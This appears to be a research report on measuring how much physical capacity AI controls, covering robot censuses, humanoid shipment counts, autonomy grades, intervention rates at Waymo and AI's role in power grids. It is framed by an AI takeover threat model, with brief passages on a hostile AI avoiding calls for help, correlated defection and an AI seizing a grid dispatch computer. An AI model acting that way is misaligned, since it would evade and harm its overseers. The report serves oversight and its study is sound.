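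- **Unstaffed shifts** are the most promising, because they happen regularly and the machines are meant to keep working. But the day shift may have loaded the materials and done the repairs, and someone may be watching from a control room elsewhere. The useful figure would be the longest time a site has run with nobody present or supervising remotely, and how much its output had dropped by the end.

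Routine records could fill the gaps between such events. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a set of them for AI companies, including the number of researchers, how researchers divide their time, capital's share of spending, how much companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, and lists of AI systems' permissions. They don't think any single metric is enough, but they expect the metrics to make up for one another's weaknesses.

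Most of these would carry over to a port or a power company with some adjustment. Capital's share of spending is the least useful there, because power stations spent heavily on equipment and little on staff long before AI. Staff numbers can also mislead, because a port that buys bigger cranes needs fewer drivers even if people still drive them all. Time records are better, since they could separate the hours staff spend driving cranes from the hours they spend watching them. Permission lists look most valuable, because they record which actions an AI may take without approval, which is very nearly the *a* in the formula.

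Such records may be hard to get. GAO looked for data on the effects of port automation and found none available, and companies may not want competitors or attackers to see what their AI is allowed to do. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only totals for a whole industry. Those totals would be enough to calculate an AI-controlled share for, say, all of a country's ports, but they would hide a single port where AI ran everything.

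## Counting robots

Robots are the easiest part of AI's physical capacity to count, because companies sell them as individual units. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), whose members are robot suppliers and national robotics associations, has compiled figures on them for three decades. These figures provide N, the number of machines in the formula for AI-controlled capacity, and a rough estimate of u, the fraction in working use, but not *a*, the fraction that AI controls.

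### Industrial robots

According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the world had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 during the year, up 11%. China installed 354,000 of these, or 59%, while the United States, the second-largest market, installed almost 38,500.

According to *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2025), most major suppliers report their installations directly to the IFR, by country, industry and application. National associations also send figures, which the IFR uses to check the suppliers' reports and to fill in for companies that don't respond. Müller, who directs the IFR's statistical department, considers the coverage almost complete. One possible gap is in China, where the national association can legally report only on its own members.

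The IFR mostly follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an industrial robot, which is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" that can be programmed in at least three axes (directions of straight or rotary movement) and works in industrial automation. A typical example is an arm that welds car bodies. "Automatically controlled" means that the robot follows a task program, a set of instructions for its movements, rather than joystick commands from a person. The definition doesn't require AI, so an arm that has repeated one weld since 2015 and an arm that uses AI to determine how to pick loose parts from a box each count as one robot.

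The IFR generally leaves out robots designed for one special machine and controlled by it. It also excludes automated storage and retrieval systems, so the automated stacking cranes at container ports are probably not among the 5 million.

The 5 million is a calculation, not a count of robots on factory floors. The IFR calls it the operational stock, the number of robots in use at a given date. Japan's association reports its own stock, but for every other country the IFR assumes that each robot works for 12 years and is then immediately withdrawn from service. The stock at the end of 2025 is therefore roughly the number of robots installed from 2014 to 2025. IFR's *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) lists installations for 2014 to 2024, which add up to about 4.45 million. The 600,000 installed in 2025 bring the total to about 5.05 million.

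This figure still includes robots that were scrapped after three years and excludes those still working after 13. Müller acknowledges this weakness. A pilot study in 2000 suggested that the average life might be closer to 15 years, but some recent low-cost robots probably last less than five. He thinks observing the actual stock won't be feasible for the foreseeable future.

The error is probably tolerable for now. The same installation figures give a stock of 4.6 million if robots last 10 years on average, and at most about 5.7 million if they last 15, assuming that no year from 2011 to 2013 had more installations than 2014. But an average life of five years would give only 2.7 million, so the estimate will get worse if cheap robots take over much of the market.

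The IFR also publishes robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 and South Korea, the leader, at 1,066. Density is a poor guide to what machines can do, because it rises when employment falls. If a company with 15 robots and 1,000 workers lays off half the workers, its density doubles from 150 to 300 with no new robots.

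### Service robots

Service robots do useful work for people or equipment, mostly outside factory automation. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, and 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly floor cleaners and lawn mowers. Consumer robot sales that year were nearly seven times the number of industrial robots in use, so a total for all robots would mostly measure sales of vacuum cleaners.

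These figures are much less reliable than the industrial ones. They come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry. A year earlier, IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) put the number of known service robot producers at 944, although many of them had nothing on sale yet. The sample also changes from year to year. Rocking Robots' *Global sales of service robots reaches 200,000 units* gives the previous sample as 294 suppliers and the previous year's consumer sales as nearly 20 million. An increase from 20 million to 34.2 million would be 71% growth, but the IFR reports 37%, which implies it now puts the earlier year at about 25 million. The IFR strongly discourages comparing one edition with another.

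Adding the industrial and service totals would also count some machines twice. When a company mounts a robot arm on a mobile platform, the arm goes into the industrial statistics and the platform into the service statistics.

### Why the humanoid counts disagree

A humanoid robot has a human-like torso and arms and can move around. Cotra and Lee both want to know how many humanoid robots factories produce, because a machine that fits into spaces built for people could in principle do many physical jobs. But there is no agreed number, even for past years.

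The IFR collected humanoid figures for the first time in 2026, and Reuters reported them in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Market research firms had already produced their own. TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reported Omdia's figure, IDC (2026) published another, and Wang's *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* (2026) reported one from Interact Analysis.

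*Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares two firms' counts for the first half of 2026 with a higher one from a Chinese industry alliance. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's update. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the highest count, which came from another Chinese industry body.

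| Period | Who counted | Humanoids | What they counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IFR | About 7,000 | Sales for industrial and professional use, robots over 140 cm only | Reuters |
| 2025 | Omdia | About 13,000 | Shipments | TechNode |
| 2025 | IDC | Over 18,000 | Shipments | IDC |
| 2025 | Interact Analysis | Over 20,000 | Production | Wang |
| First half of 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | Shipments | ChinaTechNews |
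| First half of 2026 | Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Shipments | ChinaTechNews |
| First half of 2026 | IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Shipments | Koetsier |
| First half of 2026 | Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Shipments by Chinese makers | ChinaTechNews |
| First half of 2026 | China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 | Shipments from China | Tao and Zhang |

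The IFR's count is probably the lowest because it covers the fewest kinds of robot. It excludes consumer and military humanoids. Makers report robots above and below 140 cm in the IFR's *Humanoid Robot Survey*, but the published 7,000 includes only the taller ones. Omdia's total probably includes shorter robots, since AgiBot, the largest maker in it, sells half-size models, according to Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026). The IFR survey also excludes robots that depend on remote control. Participation is voluntary, so some makers may be missing.

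The IFR counts humanoids on wheels as well as those with legs, so a leg requirement doesn't explain its low figure. Such a requirement could affect other counts, because a firm that counted only walking robots would leave out AgiBot's wheeled models.

Most of the gap of about 7,000 robots between Omdia's and Interact's totals must come from smaller makers. Wang reports that the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, together produced and shipped more than 11,000 robots. Omdia gives them about 9,400, which explains only about 1,600 of the gap. Omdia's total leaves about 3,600 robots for the smaller makers, while Interact's leaves about 9,000. IT Brief Australia published shipments for thirteen of these makers that add up to at least 5,200, so Omdia seems to have missed some makers or left out some of their models. The difference between counting robots shipped and robots made can't be the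 main cause of the gap, though a robot built in December may not ship until January. Omdia's figure also appeared in early January, when the total for the year was still an estimate.

The gaps for 2026 are harder to explain. IDC and the Committee of 100 agree that at least 95% of the robots come from China, so geography isn't the cause. Yet IDC's total implies about 24,000 Chinese robots, compared with the committee's 40,000. Counterpoint later put worldwide shipments for the first nine months at just over 38,000, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The committee's six-month count for China is therefore higher than Counterpoint's nine-month count for the whole world. The Chinese bodies may use a broader definition, or they may have counted orders as deliveries. A list of deliveries by maker would settle the question, but the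 news reports of the two high counts don't include one. Both bodies also belong to the industry they are counting, which is another reason for caution.

The firms don't agree on growth either. Counterpoint reports an increase of close to 300% compared with the first half of 2025, and IDC reports 432%. Their growth rates and 2026 totals imply that Counterpoint counted about 5,500 robots in the first half of 2025 and IDC about 4,700, so IDC's count was lower than Counterpoint's in 2025 but higher in 2026. An indicator based on these data should use one firm's series, because switching between firms could make growth look much higher or lower than it was.

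### How many humanoids do useful work

Most humanoids in these counts don't do practical work. Interact found that only about 10% of the robots produced in 2025, or roughly 2,000, went into real-world use. The rest went mainly to research, data collection and entertainment. IDC likewise found that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and similar uses, which leaves fewer than 2,700 of the 18,000 robots it counted. The two firms disagree about the total but come fairly close on the most important figure, the number of robots doing practical work.

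Even the IFR's narrow count may overstate how many robots do practical work. The IFR describes its 7,000 robots as intended for uses beyond research and entertainment, but its secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that research institutions and companies generating training data for AI had bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025. Makers may have classified the robots by intended use rather than by buyer. Bieller added that carmakers, among the most important early customers, were trying out single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers in their plants.

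A robot in "real-world use" has not necessarily replaced a worker. Wang describes most such projects at the end of 2025 as small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investment or ties between companies. He expects most robots deployed in the near term to be only semi-autonomous, with fixed rules or remote operators handling some tasks. AI therefore probably controlled fewer than 2,000 humanoids at work in 2025, though how many fewer depends on how one grades autonomy.

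The share of shipments counted by IDC that went to labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres fell from 83.8% in the first half of 2025 to about 69% in the first half of 2026. Shipments to all other destinations therefore rose about tenfold, from roughly 760 to 7,700, while total shipments rose about fivefold. The headline total understated growth in the more practical uses and greatly overstated their size. The Committee of 100 overstates the case when it cites its figure of 40,000 shipments as evidence that humanoids have entered full-scale use, because shipment figures count a robot on a stage the same as a robot in a warehouse.

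Robots in labs and on stages still matter, because people could put some of them to work later with better software. Production is therefore a better leading indicator than the number of robots in practical use, which is a better guide to what AI already controls.

Forecasters have also underestimated production before. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030. Omdia's count passed 10,000 in 2025, two years earlier than the title predicted, and Counterpoint's passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Newer forecasts are far higher, with IDC expecting more than 750,000 shipments by 2030 and Bank of America expecting 1.2 million. But Interact doesn't expect shipments for real-world applications to pass 700,000 a year until 2035.

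### What a robot census should record

The IFR's data don't show what software directs each robot, which is their most serious gap for the takeover argument. The industrial statistics sort robots by country, industry, application and mechanical type. Most of the 5 million robots repeat fixed programs, but the data don't show whether AI controls 1% or 10% of them. That tenfold difference matters more than whether the stock is 4.6 or 5.7 million.

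The data on coercive capacity are no better. The humanoid count excludes military robots, and the industrial statistics have no separate category for armed forces or police. Military drones, which probably matter far more than military humanoids currently, need a separate count.

The IFR never publishes figures for individual companies, and it withholds or merges any figure based on fewer than four non-zero reports. These confidentiality rules protect suppliers and keep the IFR within antitrust law, but they also mean outsiders can't use the data to work out how many robots one company could reach with a software update.

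A more useful census would record six things about each robot:

- whether it has worked in the past month, and for how many hours
- what it can do, such as how much it can lift and whether it can travel
- whether a fixed program, a remote operator or an AI system directs it, and which AI system
- whether anyone can change its software remotely, and who
- what kind of organisation uses it, with the police and the armed forces listed separately
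- whether people on site can stop it and do its job without it

Suppliers could answer some of these questions when they sell a robot, but not the one about what directs it. Müller notes that suppliers often struggle even to find out what a robot is for. Many sell through resellers, who may not know either, and some customers program the robots themselves. What directs a robot can also change after the sale. The census would therefore have to survey the sites where robots work every year or so.

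The census wouldn't have to visit all 5 million robots. If AI controlled 5% of them, a random sample of 1,000 would give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The sample would need to be larger in practice, because robots in the same factory often run on the same software, so checking several of them adds less information than checking robots in different places. A survey of a few thousand factories could also check how many of the robots installed in, say, 2015 are still working, which would replace the assumption that robots last 12 years with evidence. The US Census Bureau's 2021 plant survey shows that a survey on this scale is possible. The armed forces would be much harder to include, since they have good reasons to keep the answers secret.

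## Measuring how independently robots and vehicles work

Even a complete count of robots would not show how often people have to help them. An AI-directed robot that gets stuck every six minutes adds little to AI's physical capacity, because somebody has to stay nearby. Engineers have tried to describe how independently machines work by grading their designs, and companies and outside testers have measured how they perform.

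### Grading schemes for cars and robots

SAE, an association of engineers, publishes the best-known grades in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels for road vehicles, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels depend on who drives, who takes over when something goes wrong, and under what conditions the system works. At levels 0 to 2, a person watches the road even if the car steers and brakes. At level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when it requests help. A level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over, but it still works only in certain conditions, such as one part of a city in good weather. A level 5 system can drive wherever a human driver could.

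A level 4 car can cope with a problem by pulling over and stopping, so it doesn't need a person to keep it safe, but it may need one to get it to its destination. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* also distinguishes between needing a person to drive for safety and needing one to complete the trip.

Robots have no scale as widely accepted as this one. ISO 8373, the standard behind the IFR's definition of an industrial robot, has one sentence of guidance, quoted in *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (Alden and Michael, 2026). It suggests judging autonomy in a particular application by the "quality of decision-making and independence from human", but it gives no levels or method of measurement.

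Two newer schemes grade humanoids in more detail. The China Institute of Electronics released a "four-dimensional, five-level" standard in May 2025, according to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025). It uses 22 primary indicators to grade robots from L1 to L5 on perception, decision-making, physical execution and collaboration. The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA developed the Humanoid Capabilities Navigator, which rates individual capabilities from 0 to 4 in mobility, manipulation, cognition, and safety and security. It also sets the levels different jobs require. For example, loading a truck requires higher levels than operating a machine because machine operation is more structured. When Fraunhofer tried the scheme on the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, the robot did fairly well on mobility but fell well short of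 industrial requirements.

Alden and Michael work at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank that wants lawmakers to classify robots by autonomy instead of body shape. One recent US bill covers robots that move on two or four limbs, so it would miss a robot with the same arms and software on wheels. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) proposes three grades, based on who does the planning:

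- **Non-autonomous:** a person determines every movement, either in advance through a program or live by remote control.
- **Low autonomy:** the robot adapts its movements to what its sensors detect, but people have specified the possible sequences of actions.
- **High autonomy:** the robot works out the sequence itself. Told to load a dishwasher, it decides which items to pick up and where to put them.

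These schemes can give the same machine very different grades. A remotely steered humanoid with excellent balance and hands could score well for movement under the Chinese and German schemes, but it would be non-autonomous under the American one. A warehouse arm that picks items all day without help could count as low autonomy, while a humanoid that plans its own actions but fails at most of its tasks would count as high. Level numbers also aren't comparable across schemes, since level 4 is the top of Fraunhofer's scale but the second-highest level in the SAE and Chinese schemes.

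The American grades measure how much a machine decides, not how well it works. Both matter for the takeover argument, because a machine that can plan could do jobs nobody programmed it for, and a reliable machine could keep working after people stopped helping it.

### Why a design grade says little about use

Under SAE's rules, the manufacturer determines a system's level, according to a copy of the standard hosted by Alibaba Cloud. The level applies to a feature, not the whole vehicle, and the driver may not have switched the feature on. A count of cars sold with a level 3 feature would therefore not show how many miles those cars drove with it on.

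A robot's grade can also change with a software update, and the way an AI model is connected to the robot makes a large difference. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simple test when it chose from a list of ready-made movements, but in 90% of attempts at a harder test when it directed the arms from camera images. Anthropic found a similar effect in earlier models, which mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but could complete real tasks by supervising a pretrained controller. Grading either the robot or the model alone therefore makes little sense.

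### From success rates to staffing

Measuring machines in operation avoids some of these problems. The main measures, which are related by simple arithmetic, are the task success rate, human interventions per hour, machines per remote operator, and the share of time a machine spends under remote control.

Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks an hour and every failure takes a person three minutes to fix:

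| Success rate | Failures per hour | Share of the hour a person spends helping | Most robots one person could mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 50% | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 5% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0.5% | 200 |

The last column is an upper limit, because reaching it would leave the person no breaks and make robots wait whenever two failed at once. It still shows why the last few percentage points matter so much. Going from 90% to 99% cuts failures to a tenth, while the larger jump from 50% to 90% cuts them only to a fifth.

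How much help a robot needs depends on its speed as well as its success rate. A robot that attempts ten tasks an hour with a 90% success rate fails about once an hour, as does one that attempts 100 with a 99% success rate. A success rate published without a speed therefore can't show how many people are needed to help the robots.

Some failures don't require a person to step in. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), the best evidence of sustained work comes from DYNA Robotics. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human interventions. That implies about five badly folded napkins, none of which stopped the robot. But a robot that drops a part into a machine could stop a whole production line.

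### Independent tests

The most informative recent tests come from organisations that didn't build the AI models they tested. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general-purpose language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of the 100 new scenes, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

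Success varied widely by task, which the average doesn't show. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. These four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. An employer could use a robot that always succeeds at four tasks, but would have little use for one that succeeds 61% of the time at each task.

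A test on real robots gave a lower score, although the tasks were different. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, had GPT-6.2 Astra control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the model succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 previous attempts.

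Robots are improving so fast that any published grade of their independence soon goes out of date. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, tracks the share of benchmark tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the following three months. But an 80% success rate is low for unattended work. A robot doing 100 tasks an hour at that rate would fail 20 times an hour, and if each failure took a person three minutes to fix, the robot would keep that person busy full-time.

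### What companies report from factories

Google DeepMind's trial with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz produced a much higher figure, a 96% success rate, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets from loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed, working on active lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. DeepMind calls the trial a proof of concept and hasn't disclosed how many attempts it included, how long it lasted or how fast the line moved.

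Those omissions make the figure hard to interpret. If it came from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. The figure's meaning also depends on what counts as one task. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket and errors are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten brackets without a mistake only about two thirds of the time. At 100 brackets an hour it would fail four times, and one person could supervise at most five robots.

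The same AI model did worse on several laboratory tasks. The company reported success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Apollo robots using the previous model picked things up from the floor only 45.7% of the time, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The 96% is good evidence that a humanoid can do one well-defined factory job, but weak evidence about other jobs.

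*Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (Shimel, 2026), a review of the humanoid industry, labels each figure by who reported it. The table combines some of these figures with others that Rivière and Denain collected.

| Robot and work | Result | Who reported it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's Digit, moving containers at a GXO warehouse | More than 100,000 containers | Robot maker | Shimel |
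| Figure 02 at BMW | 1,250 hours over about ten months | Customer | Shimel |
| UBTech's Walker S2, selected tasks | 30–50% of human productivity | Financial Times | Shimel |
| Figure's humanoid, sorting packages in a one-hour demonstration | 95% success, about four times slower than a person | Robot maker | Rivière and Denain |
| Humanoids at the battery maker CATL, inserting connectors | 99% success at human speed | Company using the robots | Rivière and Denain |
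| Warehouse robots without a human form, picking items and unloading boxes | Over 99% success, possibly 99.9% | Roboticists in interviews | Rivière and Denain |

None of these figures includes a count of human interventions, so the totals for Digit and Figure 02 show that the robots did a fair amount of work, but not how much help they had. Moving 100,000 containers would involve about 1,000 failures at a 99% success rate and about 100 at 99.9%. Figure 02's 1,250 hours average a little under six hours per weekday.

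The warehouse robots seem closest to working unattended, but they still need people at certain points. Amazon's Vulcan arm alerts a worker when it can't handle an item, and an employee has to bring Boston Dynamics' Stretch to the container before it can start unloading. Rivière and Denain found that autonomy works best where the surroundings are controlled or mistakes are tolerable. For example, an error of ten centimetres is acceptable when a robot crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass.

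### Waymo's fleet and its remote staff

Self-driving taxis are the largest test of this kind on public roads. Waymo's cars gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The cars have no driver on board but can send questions to remote staff, who might check whether a cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle.

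Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. But some of those cars would have been charging or parked. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. If the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were driving at any moment, or 23 per agent.

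This ratio is a poor measure of how often the cars need help. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, they could answer 1.4 million requests, or about 3.5 per ride. If they spent most of their time waiting, the number of requests per ride could be close to zero.

US Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving vehicle companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to disclose this, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo knows its figure but hasn't published it. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility argued in its reply, in the same collection, that companies don't measure interventions in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead.

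Waymo makes a better argument in its letter to Markey. It says that the raw number of requests is not material, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time. These points justify publishing a more careful number rather than withholding them all. Waymo could report only the requests in which an agent's answer changed what the car did.

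Remote staff also have different powers at different companies. Waymo's agents give advice that the car can reject, and they can't steer. Specially trained Waymo staff can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February the company had done this only in training. Tesla's remote operators can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour.

Remote advice can affect what a vehicle does as much as remote steering. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car was driving itself throughout, so a record of time under remote control would not have shown the agent's role.

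### The most useful measure to require

If governments made reporting compulsory, the most informative single measure would probably be human interventions per hour of operation. It should count each time a person's input changed what the machine did, or the machine couldn't continue without help. Senator Edward J. Markey came close to requesting this in his letter, which he used to ask how often remote sessions occur and in what proportion of them a person's input alters the driving plan. His office has also announced plans for a bill that would require reporting on remote assistance.

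The other measures are easier to misread. Success rates depend heavily on the choice of task and are often reported without the robot's speed. The number of machines per operator partly reflects how cautious a company is about staffing. Time under remote control doesn't include time spent giving advice, so it would be close to zero for Waymo however often its cars needed advice.

An intervention rate also helps with the removal test by giving a rough idea of how long machines would keep working if the people disappeared. Suppose failures happen at random and each one leaves a robot stuck. At ten interventions per robot per hour, half the robots would be stuck after about four minutes. At one an hour, this would take about 40 minutes, and at one every ten hours, about seven hours. Real machines would also need charging and repairs, so they might stop sooner.

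Companies could lower their intervention rate without making their machines more capable, such as by letting them abandon difficult tasks or keeping them on easy streets. Regulators would therefore also need the number of abandoned tasks and the operating conditions. They should also separate interventions that people started from those the machine requested. Waymo's agents don't continuously watch the cars, so they normally step in only when a car requests help. A count of requests would miss a car that made a mistake without detecting it, or a hostile AI that had no reason to call for help.

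## What share of power grid and freight operations AI runs

Interventions per hour measure how well one machine operates without people, but not how much of a country's electricity or freight depends on such machines. Measuring that dependence requires identifying which decisions AI makes in a power grid or port. This can be harder than counting robots, because computers have made many of those decisions for decades.

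### How automatic the grid already is

Power grids store very little electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Several layers of control keep the two in balance, and the fastest act too quickly for a person to make any decisions.

| Layer | Typical time scale | What it does | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | About a tenth of a second | Detect a fault, such as a fallen line, and disconnect it | Settings that engineers chose in advance |
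| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds | Adjusts power stations' output to keep the grid's frequency steady | A formula |
| Economic dispatch | About every five minutes | Sets each station's output to meet demand at the lowest cost | An optimisation program |
| Day-ahead scheduling | Once a day | Chooses which stations will run in each hour of the next day | A larger optimisation program |
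| Planned switching | Minutes to weeks | Takes lines and equipment out of service and brings them back | Control-room staff |

Suppose a large power station develops a fault. Relays disconnect it almost at once. Demand then exceeds supply, so the grid's frequency, normally 50 or 60 cycles a second, starts to fall. Governors at other stations detect the fall and raise output within seconds. Automatic generation control, which runs on the grid operator's central computer, then sends those stations new targets until the frequency recovers. At the next five-minute dispatch, a program works out the cheapest way to share the load among the remaining stations, and the day-ahead program may schedule another station to run tomorrow. Control-room staff monitor the process and can overrule the programs, but they don't calculate each instruction themselves.

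None of these layers needs machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from data, so whether AI already runs the grid depends on what counts as AI.

### Broad and narrow definitions

Grid operators tend to define AI broadly. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the organisation that manages about 90% of Texas's electricity demand, counts "all techniques that allow machines to mimic or simulate human intelligence" as AI. ISON's *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024), from an international network of grid operators, uses a similar definition from the Oxford English Dictionary. A dispatch program, which finds the cheapest safe output for each generating unit, arguably qualifies under both definitions, because doing this for ERCOT's roughly 1,250 units would take a person considerable intelligence.

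A narrow definition of AI would count only systems that learned their behaviour from data, while a broad one would also count ordinary automated software. In a hypothetical grid with 10,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity, 9,800 MW comes from power stations that automatically follow an ordinary dispatch program, and 200 MW comes from batteries that a machine-learning system charges and discharges. The AI-run share is 100% under the broad definition and 2% under the narrow one. The broad figure would also have been close to 100% decades ago, so it would be of little use for detecting change.

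The narrow definition also produces odd results. ERCOT's examples of machine learning include linear regression, which fits a straight line through data points, and decision trees, which are flowcharts of if-then questions. If an engineer wrote a flowchart by hand and a program learned an identical one from data, only the learned one would count as AI.

A general-purpose model that makes plans and uses software tools might turn against its operators in the way the takeover argument describes, but neither flowchart could. It would therefore be sensible to split the narrow figure into single-purpose learned programs and general-purpose models. The general-purpose share matters most for correlated defection, and it is probably close to zero on most grids today.

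The broad figure is still useful because it shows how much capacity obeys automatic commands. An AI that gained control of the dispatch computer in the hypothetical grid could send instructions to all 10,000 MW, even though the dispatch program is decades old. The 2% estimates what AI runs now, and the 100% is closer to an upper limit on what it could reach through existing controls.

Learned forecasts fall between the two figures. The chief financial officer of Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, said that a one-degree difference in the temperature forecast can change the power it needs by about 100 MW, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The utility plans to use a Google AI weather model for its forecasts. If an ordinary scheduling program accepts such a forecast automatically, a one-degree error by the AI can change planned supply by about 100 MW, although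 AI controls none of the power stations. The effect is usually temporary, since staff and automatic controls respond once real demand differs from the forecast. But if Santee Cooper schedules too little power, emergency power could still cost it up to $100,000 an hour. A good indicator would report the capacity that AI forecasts help to schedule separately from the capacity that AI controls.

### Measuring megawatts in three modes

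Once AI is defined, the next thing to record is how people share decisions with it. In advisory operation, AI recommends and a person acts. In supervised operation, AI acts while a person watches and can intervene. In closed-loop operation, AI acts with nobody watching each decision. The most useful number for a grid would be the share of its megawatts operated in each mode.

Counting decisions instead of capacity would let fast machines dominate the total. Suppose a utility has nine gas plants and one battery, each with a capacity of 100 MW. AI recommends a new output for every gas plant every five minutes, and an operator approves it. AI also adjusts the battery every four seconds without anyone watching. In an hour, the gas plants receive 108 decisions and the battery receives 900. The battery, the only machine in closed-loop operation, therefore accounts for 89% of the decisions but only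 10% of the capacity.

Energy output is also a poor measure of AI's share of grid operations. A battery gives back slightly less electricity than it takes in, so its net output is negative, but suddenly switching it from charging to discharging can change the grid's balance by 200 MW.

Opening a switch doesn't generate electricity, so switching decisions need to be weighted instead by how much power each switch carries. If AI alone performed 900 switching operations on neighbourhood lines carrying 1 MW each, and staff approved another 100 on main lines carrying 200 MW each, AI would have made 90% of the decisions but switched only about 4% of the power.

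Supervised operation is the hardest mode to identify. An operator may have a screen showing everything a battery does, but nobody can veto a change that takes effect in four seconds. The operator can still stop the battery after noticing a bad pattern, but that is closer to auditing than to supervising. A system can reasonably be called supervised if a person could normally notice a bad action and stop it before it did serious harm. By this test, the same software might be supervised when it starts a slow power station and closed-loop when it controls a battery.

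The mode can also change within a day. A system that staff watch for eight hours and then leave running overnight is supervised for a third of the day and closed-loop for the rest. Recording only the daytime mode would greatly overstate people's role.

### What grid operators use AI for

Descriptions of grid operators' projects fairly consistently show that AI mostly forecasts, explains and recommends. No published figure breaks down a country's megawatts by mode.

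Two accounts from 2024 describe the industry's early use of AI. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, had run several trials, and *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concluded that AI had enormous potential but would take time to realise it. ISON's brief discussed AI mainly as automated decision support and described custom chatbots that answer staff questions about company policies and control-room procedures.

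A year later, ERCOT listed two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts how full batteries will be and how much power large flexible customers will use, and the other checks electricity prices for unusual movements. ERCOT saw more scope for AI to give control-room staff real-time recommendations, but it thought the unreliability of large language models limited their use in critical work. As ERCOT describes them, neither tool sends commands to a power station, but they could indirectly affect a great deal of electricity because the grid has 142.6 gigawatts of installed capacity.

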